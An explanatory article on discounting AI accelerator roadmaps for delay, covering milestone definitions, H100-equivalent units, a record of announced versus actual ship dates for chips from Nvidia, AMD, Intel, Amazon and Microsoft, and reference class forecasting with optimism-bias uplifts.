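# Discounting accelerator roadmaps for delay and building uncertainty ranges in AI compute forecasts

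## What does a roadmap announce, and what does a compute forecast need?

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The companies that design accelerators publish roadmaps, often years ahead, that list a date and a performance figure for each coming generation. AI compute is the total capacity of the accelerators in use in the world, a country or a company. Forecasters of AI compute rely on roadmaps because little else about future chips is public. But a roadmap only describes products, so forecasters still have to estimate how many machines will be working on a particular day.

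Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is a convenient example because the company reported its progress every few months between August 2025 and November 2026.

### The dates of one chip

"Available" can refer to at least nine events, listed below in their usual order with what Nvidia or the press reported for Rubin.

1. Unveiling: the company presents the chip and its specifications. Nvidia (2026) held the formal launch on 5 January 2026, but the name was public well before that. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of fast AI progress, already projected in April 2025 that Rubin would enter mass production in late 2026.
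2. First silicon: the first finished chips come back from the factory. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August 2025, management described the Rubin chips as "in fab". By the January launch all six chips of the platform were back from the manufacturers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026).
3. Samples: selected customers receive early units to test. The nearest thing to a date is a remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, which Bloomberg reported in January: customers would soon be able to try the technology.
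4. "Full production": a phrase without a fixed meaning. Nvidia used it in January 2026 and again in August.
5. First shipment: the first sold units leave for a customer. On 31 May 2026 Nvidia (2026) set the start of production shipments for "this fall". They had begun by the results of late August, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026).
6. Volume shipment: units leave at something like the planned full rate. In August 2025 Nvidia had promised volume production for 2026, without a month.
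7. Recorded revenue: the sale enters the company's accounts. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported.
8. Installation: the customer places the hardware in a data center and connects power, cooling and network. Nvidia gave no separate date for this, only a figure of about one month for its largest cloud customers to bring the systems into production.
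9. Operation: the hardware does useful work. In its report on the August results, Verdict, a business news site, listed racks operating at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

The first unit and the bulk of the units pass through this list at different times. Some Rubin racks were running in August, when most of the chips behind the October quarter's revenue had probably not left the factory. Nvidia said in January that Rubin products would be available from partners in the second half of 2026. The August shipments made that true, but a handful of racks shipped on 31 December would have done so too, with about four months less output for a forecaster to count.

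"Full production" caused the most confusion. Nvidia applied the phrase to Rubin on 5 January, but on 31 May it described Rubin as "ramping into full production", which sounds like an earlier stage. On 26 August Nvidia (2026) called Rubin "now in full production", while Verdict's report on the same results still described it as ramping. Journalists drew different conclusions from the January wording. Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA’s ‘Revolutionary’ Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, concluded that Rubin was almost two quarters early. ServeTheHome (2026) took the launch as a sign that everything remained on schedule, and noted that the hardware was not shipping and that the production ramp would not start before the second half of the year.

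ServeTheHome was right about shipments. The October quarter was the first with production shipments, so they started between late July and late August, which is within the window Nvidia gave in January and a little before the "fall" it gave in May. One reading that fits all the statements is that the factories had begun making the final design in January, but finished racks in quantity were still half a year away. A forecaster who followed Zuhair and moved the whole ramp (the rise from first shipments to full volume) forward by two quarters would have counted many chips that did not exist.

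From here on, slippage therefore means the time between the date announced for a milestone and the date that same milestone was reached. Comparing an announced "production" date with a first-shipment date can suggest a delay that didn't happen or hide one that did, because the two terms refer to different milestones. Nvidia also does not commit to its dates. Both the January and the May release close with a notice that timing is "subject to change and remains at the sole discretion of NVIDIA".

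### What to count, and in which unit

Before an accelerator can ship, it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as well as a logic chip. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic chip and feed it data, and advanced packaging joins the two. Either can limit output however many logic chips the foundry makes. Dean expected HBM and packaging, rather than the supply of silicon wafers, to hold the growth of AI chip production to about 1.65 times a year through 2027. A rack-scale system needs still more parts, because it is a whole cabinet of accelerators, processors and switches that works as one machine. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) and several kinds of networking chip, so a shortage of any one part can delay the whole rack.

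"GPU" can mean a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, which can hold several dies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a dataset of AI chip sales, encountered this ambiguity with Blackwell. Huang said six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped through October 2025, but he was counting dies. Each Blackwell package holds two, so three million packages had shipped. A forecaster who multiplied six million by the performance of a full package would have estimated twice the actual compute.

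The same problem is worse for performance. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024. Here, one H100e is 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, the peak rate of one H100. A chip's value in H100e is its own peak dense 8-bit rate divided by that number. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers allow more operations per second at lower precision. "Dense" means that the rate excludes the speed-up some chips can get by skipping zeros in the data.

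At the January launch, Rubin's headline figure was 50 petaflops, or 50,000 trillion operations per second, for inference (running a finished model) in a 4-bit format. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit rate makes one Rubin appear equal to 25 H100s. If Rubin's 4-bit rate is twice its 8-bit rate, as is common, the change of format alone doubles the ratio. Dean's April 2025 projection, made in 16-bit operations, put Rubin at six H100s. Some of the gap between 6 and 25 may be real improvement on what Dean expected, but measuring it requires both figures in the same format. If a forecast adds chips from several generations using the highest figure each maker published, part of the growth it shows will come from changes in number format.

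The choice of 8-bit is a convention, and H100e is a unit for adding up hardware that doesn't measure how useful the hardware is for a given job. Dean also works in H100e, through a closely related measure that multiplies the arithmetic rate by the bit length (about 15,800 for an H100). But Dean uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of a model a company can run, because memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for that task.

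A last distinction is between stock and flow. The stock is all compute installed at a date, and the flow is what a period adds. Dean's forecast gives both, in millions of H100e:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: produced in the year | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock: available at year's end | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

On these numbers, chips made in 2027 account for 60% of the stock at the end of that year, and chips made in 2026 and 2027 together account for 85%. Most of the forecast stock was therefore still on roadmaps when Dean wrote. In a market growing this fast, a delay of a few months in the newest generation changes the total far more than it would in a mature industry.

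### The compute identity

The pieces fit together in one accounting identity. For a date T:

compute running at T = sum over chip generations of (units shipped by T − L) × (H100e per unit) − compute retired by T

L is the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a working data center. A chip is "running" if it is installed and switched on, regardless of how much of the time it is busy.

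A roadmap supplies only part of this. It gives an advertised performance per unit, usually in a format that needs converting, and some indication of when shipments will begin. It gives almost no information about how fast the number of shipped units then grows. Nvidia's January release comes closest to giving a volume where it states that Microsoft's new data centers will scale to "hundreds of thousands" of Vera Rubin Superchips (one CPU joined to two GPUs), but it gives no date. A roadmap also doesn't cover the deployment lag, which depends on customers and their buildings, or retirements, which depend on chips sold years ago.

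Forecasters cannot look up the number of units even after the fact, because Nvidia rarely discloses it. Epoch AI estimates it by taking the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splitting it between chip types with the help of management's comments, and dividing by an estimated price. For Blackwell this gave 2.54 million units through October 2025, about 15% below the three million that Huang's statement implies. For Hopper, the H100's generation, it gave 4.3 million, compared with Huang's figure of 4 million. These are good results for an indirect method, but they mean that even estimates of past units, which are easier to make than forecasts, carry an error of roughly this size.

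The same method gives a rough estimate of Rubin's initial volume. If each Rubin GPU sold for the $38,000 to $49,000 that Epoch AI estimates for its predecessor, the GB300, revenue of $20 billion would correspond to about 410,000 to 530,000 GPUs. The true count is probably lower, because the $20 billion covers the whole platform, not just the GPUs, and a new generation tends to cost more.

Retirements matter least for now. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. Even if every accelerator in Dean's stock at the end of 2023 had left service by the end of 2027, the loss would be 4 million H100e out of 100 million.

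### Late, fewer or weaker

An announced chip can arrive late, ship in smaller numbers or perform worse than promised, and each failure affects a different part of the identity. In a hypothetical example, a maker announces a chip worth 5 H100e, with shipments of 100,000 units a month starting on 1 July, and customers need one month to get a unit running. If the announcement holds, the 500,000 units shipped from July to November are running by 31 December and provide 2.5 million H100e. The table compares this with a two-month delay, a supply of 80,000 units a month, and a chip that turns out to be worth 4 H100e, at the end of the first year and of the next.

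| | Running at first year's end (million H100e) | Share of plan | Running a year later (million H100e) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 2.5 | 100% | 8.5 | 100% |
| Two months late | 1.5 | 60% | 7.5 | 88% |
| 80,000 units a month | 2.0 | 80% | 6.8 | 80% |
| 4 H100e per unit | 2.0 | 80% | 6.8 | 80% |
| All three | 0.96 | 38% | 4.8 | 56% |

Lateness hurts most soon after the launch. The delay costs one million H100e on both dates, but that is 40% of the plan at first and 12% a year on. A shortfall in volume or in performance takes the same share for as long as it lasts. So a forecaster with a near date in view should worry mainly about the calendar, and one who looks several years out should worry more about supply and specifications. (Real output climbs gradually, which makes the early months thinner than in this example.)

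A shortfall in volume is also the hardest failure to see from outside, because a chip can arrive on its announced date and at its announced speed, but in half the expected number, without any company statement being false. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next fiscal year. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reported Huang's explanation that demand was well above that and supply determined the figure. Three months later Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity, as Tom's Hardware reported. Volume forecasts can evidently be too low as well.

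### Why planners need a range

Dean described the production forecast as "uncertain but informed" and then gave single values of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 and 62 gigawatts of data-center power to run them. A utility deciding now whether to build for that load would want to know how likely 40 or 80 gigawatts is, because unused power plants and unpowered chips are both expensive, but not equally so. Single values don't give those probabilities.

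A 90% interval can be more useful. It is a range that the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. For the invented chip, two forecasters might both expect 2.5 million H100e by the end of the year, but one gives a 90% interval of 2.3 to 2.7 million and the other gives 1.0 to 3.5 million. A laboratory that needs at least 2 million for a training run can go ahead on the first forecast, because the chance of a shortfall is below 5%. On the second forecast, that chance is between 5% and 50%, depending on the shape of the distribution, and the laboratory would do well to get a closer estimate before it commits.

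A published margin is hard to interpret without a stated probability. Nvidia guided to revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter to October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* reported actual revenue of $115.8 billion, well above the $110.2 billion top of the range, which the company had set less than three months earlier. Nvidia gave no probability for that range, so the miss does not show that anyone's 90% interval was wrong. The Rubin dates came with no range beyond the vague "second half" and "this fall".

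## How late have announced accelerators been?

Nvidia did not state a probability for its Rubin dates, so a forecaster has to estimate the likely error from how earlier announcements turned out. The table below covers 18 chips and systems from five companies. For each one, it lists the first date the company publicly gave for a milestone and the date the product reached it. The actual dates come from the companies' later statements or from major news outlets.

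Companies often name a window, such as a quarter or a half-year. A product counts as on time if it arrived before the window closed, and slippage is measured from the window's last day. This rule favours the companies. "Not yet known" means the window is still open or the outcome is unsettled.

| Product | Milestone | Announced date (and when the company gave it) | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
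| Nvidia A100 | Shipment | None before the unveiling | Shipping at the unveiling, May 2020 | On time, but no test |
| Nvidia H100 | First shipments | Third quarter of 2022 (March 2022) | August to October 2022 | On time |
| Nvidia DGX H100, a server with eight H100s | Systems available | Third quarter of 2022 (March 2022) | 2023 | Late, 3 months or more |
| Nvidia Blackwell GPU (B200 and GB200) | First production shipments | Quarter to late July 2024 (May 2024) | Quarter to late January 2025 | Late, 3 to 6 months |
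| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | First racks to customers | Later in 2024 (March 2024) | November 2024 | On time; volume came later |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Systems from partners | Second half of 2025 (March 2025) | July 2025 | On time |
| Nvidia Rubin | First production shipments | Second half of 2026 (March 2025) | August 2026 | On time |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra GPU | First shipments | Second half of 2027 (March 2025) | Still ahead | Not yet known |
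| Nvidia Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra | First shipments | Second half of 2027 (March 2025) | Reported slip to 2028, which Nvidia denies | Not yet known |
| AMD MI300X | Launch and start of ramp | Fourth quarter of 2023 (mid-2023) | December 2023 | On time |
| AMD MI350 series | Availability | 2025 (June 2024) | June 2025 | On time |
| AMD MI400 series and Helios rack | Launch | 2026 (June 2025) | Unsettled | Not yet known |
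| Intel Ponte Vecchio | Delivery for the Aurora supercomputer | 2021 (November 2019) | June 2023 | Late, about 18 months |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | General availability | Third quarter of 2024 (April 2024) | Launch on 24 September 2024 | On time |
| Intel Falcon Shores | Launch | 2024 (February 2022) | Moved to 2025, withdrawn in January 2025 | Cancelled |
| Amazon Trainium2 | General availability | 2024 (November 2023) | 3 December 2024 | On time |
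| Amazon Trainium3 | General availability | Late 2025 (December 2024) | 2 December 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Mass production | 2025 (press account only) | 2026 | Late, 6 months or more, by the same account |

The A100 was already shipping when Nvidia unveiled it, so there was no forecast to check. Of the other 17 entries, 14 have an outcome. Nine of those products were on time, four were late, and Intel cancelled one.

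Some of these marks depend on a judgement. Nvidia promised the H100 for "the third quarter" without saying whether it meant the calendar quarter or its fiscal quarter, which ran until 30 October 2022. The company recorded its first H100 shipments in that fiscal quarter, but its partners' first products were due only in October, so they were up to a month late if it meant the calendar quarter. Intel promised "general availability" for Gaudi 3 and then held a launch event in the last week of the window. The chip was on time only if the launch counts as general availability. Although Gaudi 3 roughly kept its date, it fell short in volume. About a month after the launch, Intel said it would miss its 2024 sales target of $500 million for Gaudi.

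The Maia 200 entry has the weakest evidence, because Microsoft had given no public date. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2025 that mass production had moved from 2025 to 2026 after design changes and staff losses. Microsoft presented the finished chip on 26 January 2026 and said it was already running in a data center in Iowa. The delay is less than a month if measured from the end of 2025 to that presentation, but neither the presentation nor the first installation shows when mass production began.

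Both Trainium chips were on time, but Amazon released each one at its annual customer conference in early December. A forecaster who took "2024" to mean the middle of the year would have expected customers to have Trainium2 five months before they did.

Ponte Vecchio has the longest measured delay. Intel planned to make the chip with its own 7-nanometer process, but in July 2020 it disclosed that the process's yield (the share of chips that work) was about a year behind its internal target. Intel then turned to TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, for the main computing parts. The design was also hard to build because it joined 47 separate pieces of silicon in one package.

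### Blackwell: from a design flaw to full volume

When Nvidia unveiled Blackwell on 18 March 2024, it said that partners would offer products "later this year". On the results call in May, Huang said that production shipments would start in the quarter ending in late July and ramp up in the next quarter, and that customers would have data centers running in the quarter ending in January 2025.

On 2 August The Information reported that Nvidia had told Microsoft and another large cloud company about a design flaw in its Blackwell chips. Engineers had found the flaw unusually late, and it would delay the chips by three months or more, with large shipments not expected until the first quarter of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, linked the flaw to the new packaging method that joins Blackwell's two dies.

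Nvidia first responded that it had begun sampling broadly and that production was on track to ramp in the second half of the year. It declined to comment further on rumours. The response was compatible with the report, because a ramp that began in December would still have fallen in the second half. It was also less specific than Huang's statement in May, which had named a quarter.

On 28 August Nvidia confirmed part of the story. It had changed the mask of the Blackwell GPU to improve the yield, and the production ramp would now begin in the quarter from late October to late January. A mask is a template for printing one layer of a chip's circuits. If a company changes one late, the factory has to run new wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) through the affected steps, which takes months. Nvidia did not use the word "flaw" in August. On 23 October, almost twelve weeks after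 the first report, Huang said in Copenhagen that Blackwell had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that the fault was entirely Nvidia's.

The racks also had problems. The GB200 NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell GPUs into one liquid-cooled cabinet that draws about 120 kilowatts, far more than most server cabinets of the time. In mid-November *The Information* reported that the GPUs overheated when connected in these racks and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. Nvidia called such changes normal and expected. Dell began the first customer shipments that same month, to the cloud company CoreWeave. But the problems continued into 2025, and in May the *Financial Times* reported that suppliers had only recently overcome leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips.

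Blackwell sales exceeded Nvidia's revised plan. In August 2024 the company expected "several billion" dollars of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending in late January 2025, and it recorded $11 billion. Huang said in February 2025 that the problem had probably caused a delay of a couple of months. By then Nvidia was also selling Blackwell in conventional eight-GPU servers, which didn't depend on the new rack. Rack output reached about 1,000 a week by August 2025.

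Whether Blackwell was late therefore depends on which promise a forecaster uses. Nvidia kept its March promise of products within the year. In May it promised production shipments by July, and it missed that date by three to six months. The May promise was more useful for counting chips. Huang made it at most about ten weeks before the window closed, so even a near-term date can slip when a fault appears at the last stage before volume production.

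### The Kyber rack: a report and a denial

Nvidia's Kyber cabinet was to hold Rubin Ultra, the chip planned to follow Rubin in 2027. The existing cabinet, Oberon, holds 72 GPU packages. Kyber would hold 144, all exchanging data over short copper connections as if they were one machine, a group called a scale-up domain. A larger domain helps with models too big to run efficiently on fewer chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) described the part said to cause the delay, a midplane. This is a rigid circuit board in the middle of the cabinet, with computing trays plugged into one side and switch trays into the other. It replaces the cable bundles of earlier racks, because a rack this size would need more than 20,000 separate cables. According to trade analyses, the board consists of three 26-layer sections pressed into a 78-layer stack,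 with an area close to a square meter and gaps of 25 micrometers or less between the copper lines. More layers make it harder to keep the signals clean, and every link between GPUs in the cabinet runs through this board.

Huang showed the board on stage in March 2026. On 5 July, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was still hard to manufacture. If the old target was the second half of 2027, that delay puts the first racks in the second half of 2028.

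SemiAnalysis added that Nvidia had also dropped its fallback, a pair of Oberon racks bolted back to back and called NVL72x2. Cloud companies had objected to its awkward layout and the work of operating it, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. A still larger system, which would link eight racks optically, was also likely to be late or scarce. The regular 2026 Rubin chips use the Oberon rack and were not part of the reported delay.

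Nvidia replied on 6 July, "Our roadmap is intact," and gave no details when Tom's Hardware asked further questions. Tom's Hardware noted that this could mean the original roadmap or one that Nvidia had already revised. The trade newspaper Digitimes treated the reply as a denial. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported Nvidia's position that its product roadmap was unchanged.

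Nvidia's later statements have not settled the matter:

- On 15 July Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the rumoured delay, as Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.
- On 26 August Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, described the product line on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She mentioned neither Kyber nor Rubin Ultra.
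- On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said in Nvidia's results release that "our roadmap is on track". She did not name the rack.
- On 1 December the company unveiled a product called Kyber Galaxy, which is a different machine.

The evidence for the slip is weak. The press accounts trace back to one SemiAnalysis thread, so having several of them doesn't strengthen the case. SemiAnalysis did give a specific, plausible mechanism and named a cancelled fallback that customers would know about. Nvidia's denial is not strong evidence against the slip either. The company gave a similarly general answer in August 2024 to a report that proved largely right, though it would presumably answer a false report the same way.

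Nvidia's silence about the rack is a little more informative. The company had several chances to repeat that Kyber would ship in 2027, and each time it spoke only of the roadmap in general. A slip into 2028 therefore looks more likely than not, but it is unconfirmed, so the table entry has to stay open.

### Chip delays and rack delays

A rack delay reduces the amount of running compute only if some of the chips aren't installed in other systems instead. Suppose a maker produces 100,000 chips a month and its new rack is six months late, so it makes 600,000 chips during the delay. If buyers of three quarters of them accept an older rack, the other 150,000 chips have to wait. If no other system can hold the chip, all 600,000 have to wait.

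The H100 was close to the harmless case. Nvidia's own DGX H100 server slipped into 2023, partly because it needed an Intel processor that did not launch until that January. But the H100 itself was already shipping, and other manufacturers could build it into servers with different processors. Blackwell was in between, because many customers had planned for the NVL72 rack and could not simply switch to servers with a different layout and type of cooling.

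Supply-chain sources in Taiwan cited in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) thought a delay to the Kyber rack was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip roadmap. Rubin Ultra could ship in Oberon racks in 2027 instead. The rack delay itself would then have little effect on a forecast of the world's total compute in H100-equivalents. But customers would lose the larger scale-up domain. Tom's Hardware expected the largest domain available with Rubin Ultra in 2027 to be the same size as the one Oberon already offers. That loss can matter a good deal to a laboratory that plans one very large model.

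New racks may also help explain which products ran late. Blackwell had a new rack and a new way of joining dies, and both caused trouble. Blackwell Ultra used the same rack and software as Blackwell. Nvidia converted its production lines to Blackwell Ultra in late July and early August 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA confirms Rubin chips already in fab ready for volume production*. Kress then described rack output as "back at full speed" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which suggests that output dipped only briefly during the change. Rubin also reused the Oberon rack and shipped early in its window.

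AMD delivered the MI300X in the quarter it had named, even though it was also a complicated new design, with dies stacked on top of one another. The table contains too few cases to show how much more delay a forecaster should add for new designs than for updates of old ones.

### Slips hidden by a new name or a new design

A company can change a product so much that there is no obvious later date to compare with the original one. Nvidia's Rubin CPX is a recent example. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that the chip would be available at the end of 2026 and would process a model's input before the model generates an answer. The design had 128 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory and shared a rack with the regular Rubin GPUs.

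Nvidia did not mention CPX at its main conference in March 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports that Nvidia then said it had not cancelled the chip, but that a product of this kind would apparently not return until Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. It also reports that the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo later said CPX would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 after all, with 288 gigabytes of HBM and its own rack. Hardwareluxx thought the new memory would probably require a completely new chip design.

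If Kuo is right, the chip sold as CPX would arrive about one quarter late, but it would have a different design that replaces the cancelled 2025 one. This would count as a short delay in a record that tracks product names and as a cancellation in one that tracks designs.

Falcon Shores went through a similar change before Intel dropped it as a product. Intel announced it in February 2022 as a combination of general-purpose and graphics processors for 2024. In March 2023 Intel moved it to 2025 and cancelled Rialto Bridge, the successor to Ponte Vecchio that was due before it. In May 2023 Intel dropped the general-purpose part, leaving a GPU. In January 2025 Intel said it would use the chip only for internal testing and pointed customers to a successor, Jaguar Shores. Intel's roadmap still included a future accelerator at each step, which made the loss easy to overlook.

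The Aurora supercomputer's measured delay depends on which target date is used. The 18-month delay in the table is measured from the 2021 target. But Intel and its partners first announced Aurora in 2015, with a 2018 target and a different processor, Knights Hill. Intel cancelled that chip in 2017, and the project got a new design and a new date. Someone relying on the original plan waited about four and a half years beyond the end of 2018 for the machine's compute.

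Nvidia's rack names need care because the number in them has changed meaning. In March 2025 Nvidia called its planned Kyber rack NVL576, counting four dies in each of 144 packages. In 2026 it called the same rack NVL144 because it had gone back to counting packages. By then NVL576 referred to a separate system of eight linked Oberon racks with 72 packages each. Around the end of June 2026, Nvidia also replaced the four-die Rubin Ultra with a two-die version, according to Tom's Hardware. A full Kyber rack would then contain 288 dies, so even if it arrived in 2027 as announced, it would have half the announced number of dies.

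Kyber Galaxy could also be mistaken for the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra. It is a version of the existing Vera Rubin NVL72 that Nvidia re-engineered with SpaceX to operate in orbit, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. It has 72 Rubin GPUs, half as many packages as the Rubin Ultra rack. International Business Times' *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026) reported that Nvidia plans to begin launching these systems in 2027. A database that matched products by name could then list "Kyber" as delivered in 2027 even if no Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra had left a factory.

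The name "Rubin" will need the same caution because it covers more than one chip. In November 2026 Nvidia introduced a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulation, which it expects to have available in 2028, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The 2028 date does not show whether the 2026 Rubin was on time.

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by recording, at the time of the announcement, what the company promised: the number of dies per package, the type of memory, the number of packages per rack and the milestone that the date refers to. If a product with a different design later ships under the same name, the original product counts as cancelled and the new one gets its own entry, with the date it was first announced.

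### Gaps in the record

The table covers only announced or leaked products, so it omits chips that companies abandoned without the public hearing of them. Companies also choose when to announce. One that waits until production is secure will look punctual, as Nvidia did with the A100, while one that presents its plans three years ahead runs a greater risk of missing its dates. The marks therefore partly measure how cautiously a company announces its products.

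Vague launch dates hide delays that fall within the window. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab* gave Rubin's date as the "second half of 2026". Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* later reported a narrower target, with first shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and a volume ramp in the fourth. The August shipments met the third-quarter target, which is better evidence of punctuality than meeting the original one. Few of the other entries allow such a check. For MI350 and Trainium2, the window was a whole calendar year.

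Most entries also record first units, because companies seldom give a date for volume shipments. The GB200 rack is marked on time, yet suppliers were still fixing leaks about half a year after the first shipment. That mark is almost useless to a forecaster who wants to know how many chips were running at the end of 2024.

Finally, 14 outcomes are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Five of them (36%) were delays or cancellations. Even if all 14 were independent draws from the same process, a 90% interval for the underlying failure rate would run from about 15% to 61%. They are not independent, because six are Nvidia products, two of those six belong to the same Blackwell launch, and TSMC made most of the chips in the table. The three open entries could also change the observed share of failures, to 29% if all three products keep their dates or 47% if all three miss them.

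## How is a record of delays turned into a haircut?

Of the 14 accelerators and systems with a known outcome, nine arrived on time, four arrived late and one never arrived. To correct the next announced date, a forecaster has to turn that record into a haircut, either a delay added to the date or a cut in the expected amount of compute. The standard method is reference class forecasting, which predicts how a new project will turn out from the outcomes of comparable past projects, called the reference class. The method comes from psychology, and governments use it mainly for roads and railways.

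### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that forecasters have. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a chip's design and its maker's latest statement. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out. People rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

Someone who plans a project step by step tends to underestimate how long it will take, because a single failed step can delay the whole project. Suppose a rack needs ten parts, and each has a 95% chance of arriving on time. If the parts are independent, the chance that all ten arrive on time is 60%. People underestimate the combined risk because each separate risk looks small. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the length of every step at random thousands of times, doesn't fix this by itself. *Reference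 Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) classes the result as still an inside view and prone to underestimation.

The inside view forecasts from the details of the project itself, while the outside view starts with how long such projects usually take. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that adding a "slippage factor" to one's own plan would give the same benefit as the outside view. The original date acts as an anchor, so the corrected date usually stays too close to it. A forecaster who adds whatever margin feels prudent to a company's date will probably add too little.

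They also suggested predicting overruns when the projects are hard to compare. Intel's Ponte Vecchio and Amazon's Trainium3 had little in common as engineering projects, but both had a promised date, so their delays can go in one table.

The method as governments use it has three steps, which Flyvbjerg (2006) set out in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
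2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in the class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg illustrates them with Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated that it needed another 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, was then asked about similar teams at the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years. The expert had known the distribution but had not used it for his own estimate. His answer had two parts, a chance of never finishing and a range of times for those who did finish, and a forecast for accelerators needs both.

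### Uplifts in British government appraisals

The UK Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* applies this idea to public spending. It tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration by a percentage, called an optimism-bias uplift. The category closest to accelerators is "equipment/development", which includes manufactured equipment, software development and leading-edge projects. Its uplift runs from 10% to 54% for duration and from 10% to 200% for capital cost.

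The upper figure is the average overrun that a study of past projects found at the outline stage. It is not a worst case, since some projects overran by more. Officials start from the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital has a planned building time of 28 months and an upper uplift of 39%, which gives about 39 months. The planners then hire experienced contractors, reuse a proven design and investigate the site. These and other steps remove about 24% of the uplift, which lowers the estimate to about 36 months.

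HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still takes a generic uplift from this guidance, but tells organisations to use their own evidence first if they have any. It also shows how to reduce an uplift in proportion to the risk that planners have prevented. For example, a £66 million uplift falls to £36 million after they remove a £30 million risk. A forecaster could similarly reduce the haircut when a chip passes a milestone. Getting the first silicon back from the factory removes some risks but not all, since Nvidia's engineers found the Blackwell flaw unusually late.

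Adding a percentage of the planned time works badly for accelerators. In March 2025, Nvidia promised to ship Rubin within a window that closed 21 months later. An uplift of 54% would have added 11 months to the forecast for a chip that arrived on time. In May 2024, Nvidia promised to ship Blackwell within a window that closed about ten weeks later. The same uplift would have added five or six weeks, but the actual delay was three to six months. A fault can take months to fix even when little of the schedule is left. With so few cases, it is simpler to set the haircut in months.

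### Do uplifts improve forecasts?

The evidence for reference class forecasting is favourable but mostly concerns construction costs. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects reviewed it in the UK Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). A study of 420 building projects in Turkey found that the method predicted costs better than other methods, especially early in a project. For a hydropower dam at Bujagali, it gave a more reliable cost estimate. Two studies, of nine and ten British offshore wind farms, concluded that it made delivery on time and on budget more likely. The wind farm result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a more generous budget is easier to keep whether or not it is accurate.

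The consultancy also had an interest in the answer, since its database had absorbed the one that Flyvbjerg built. The department commissioned an independent check, *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021). The reviewers agreed that an outside view was most suitable for early stages, when planners know little about a project's parts, but they could not repeat the analysis because the data were confidential. They asked for a test on projects that the consultancy had not used to set the uplifts, and for a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times with some projects left out at random. They also thought that the 200% uplift for IT costs "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)". The newer data gave 69% at the earliest stage.

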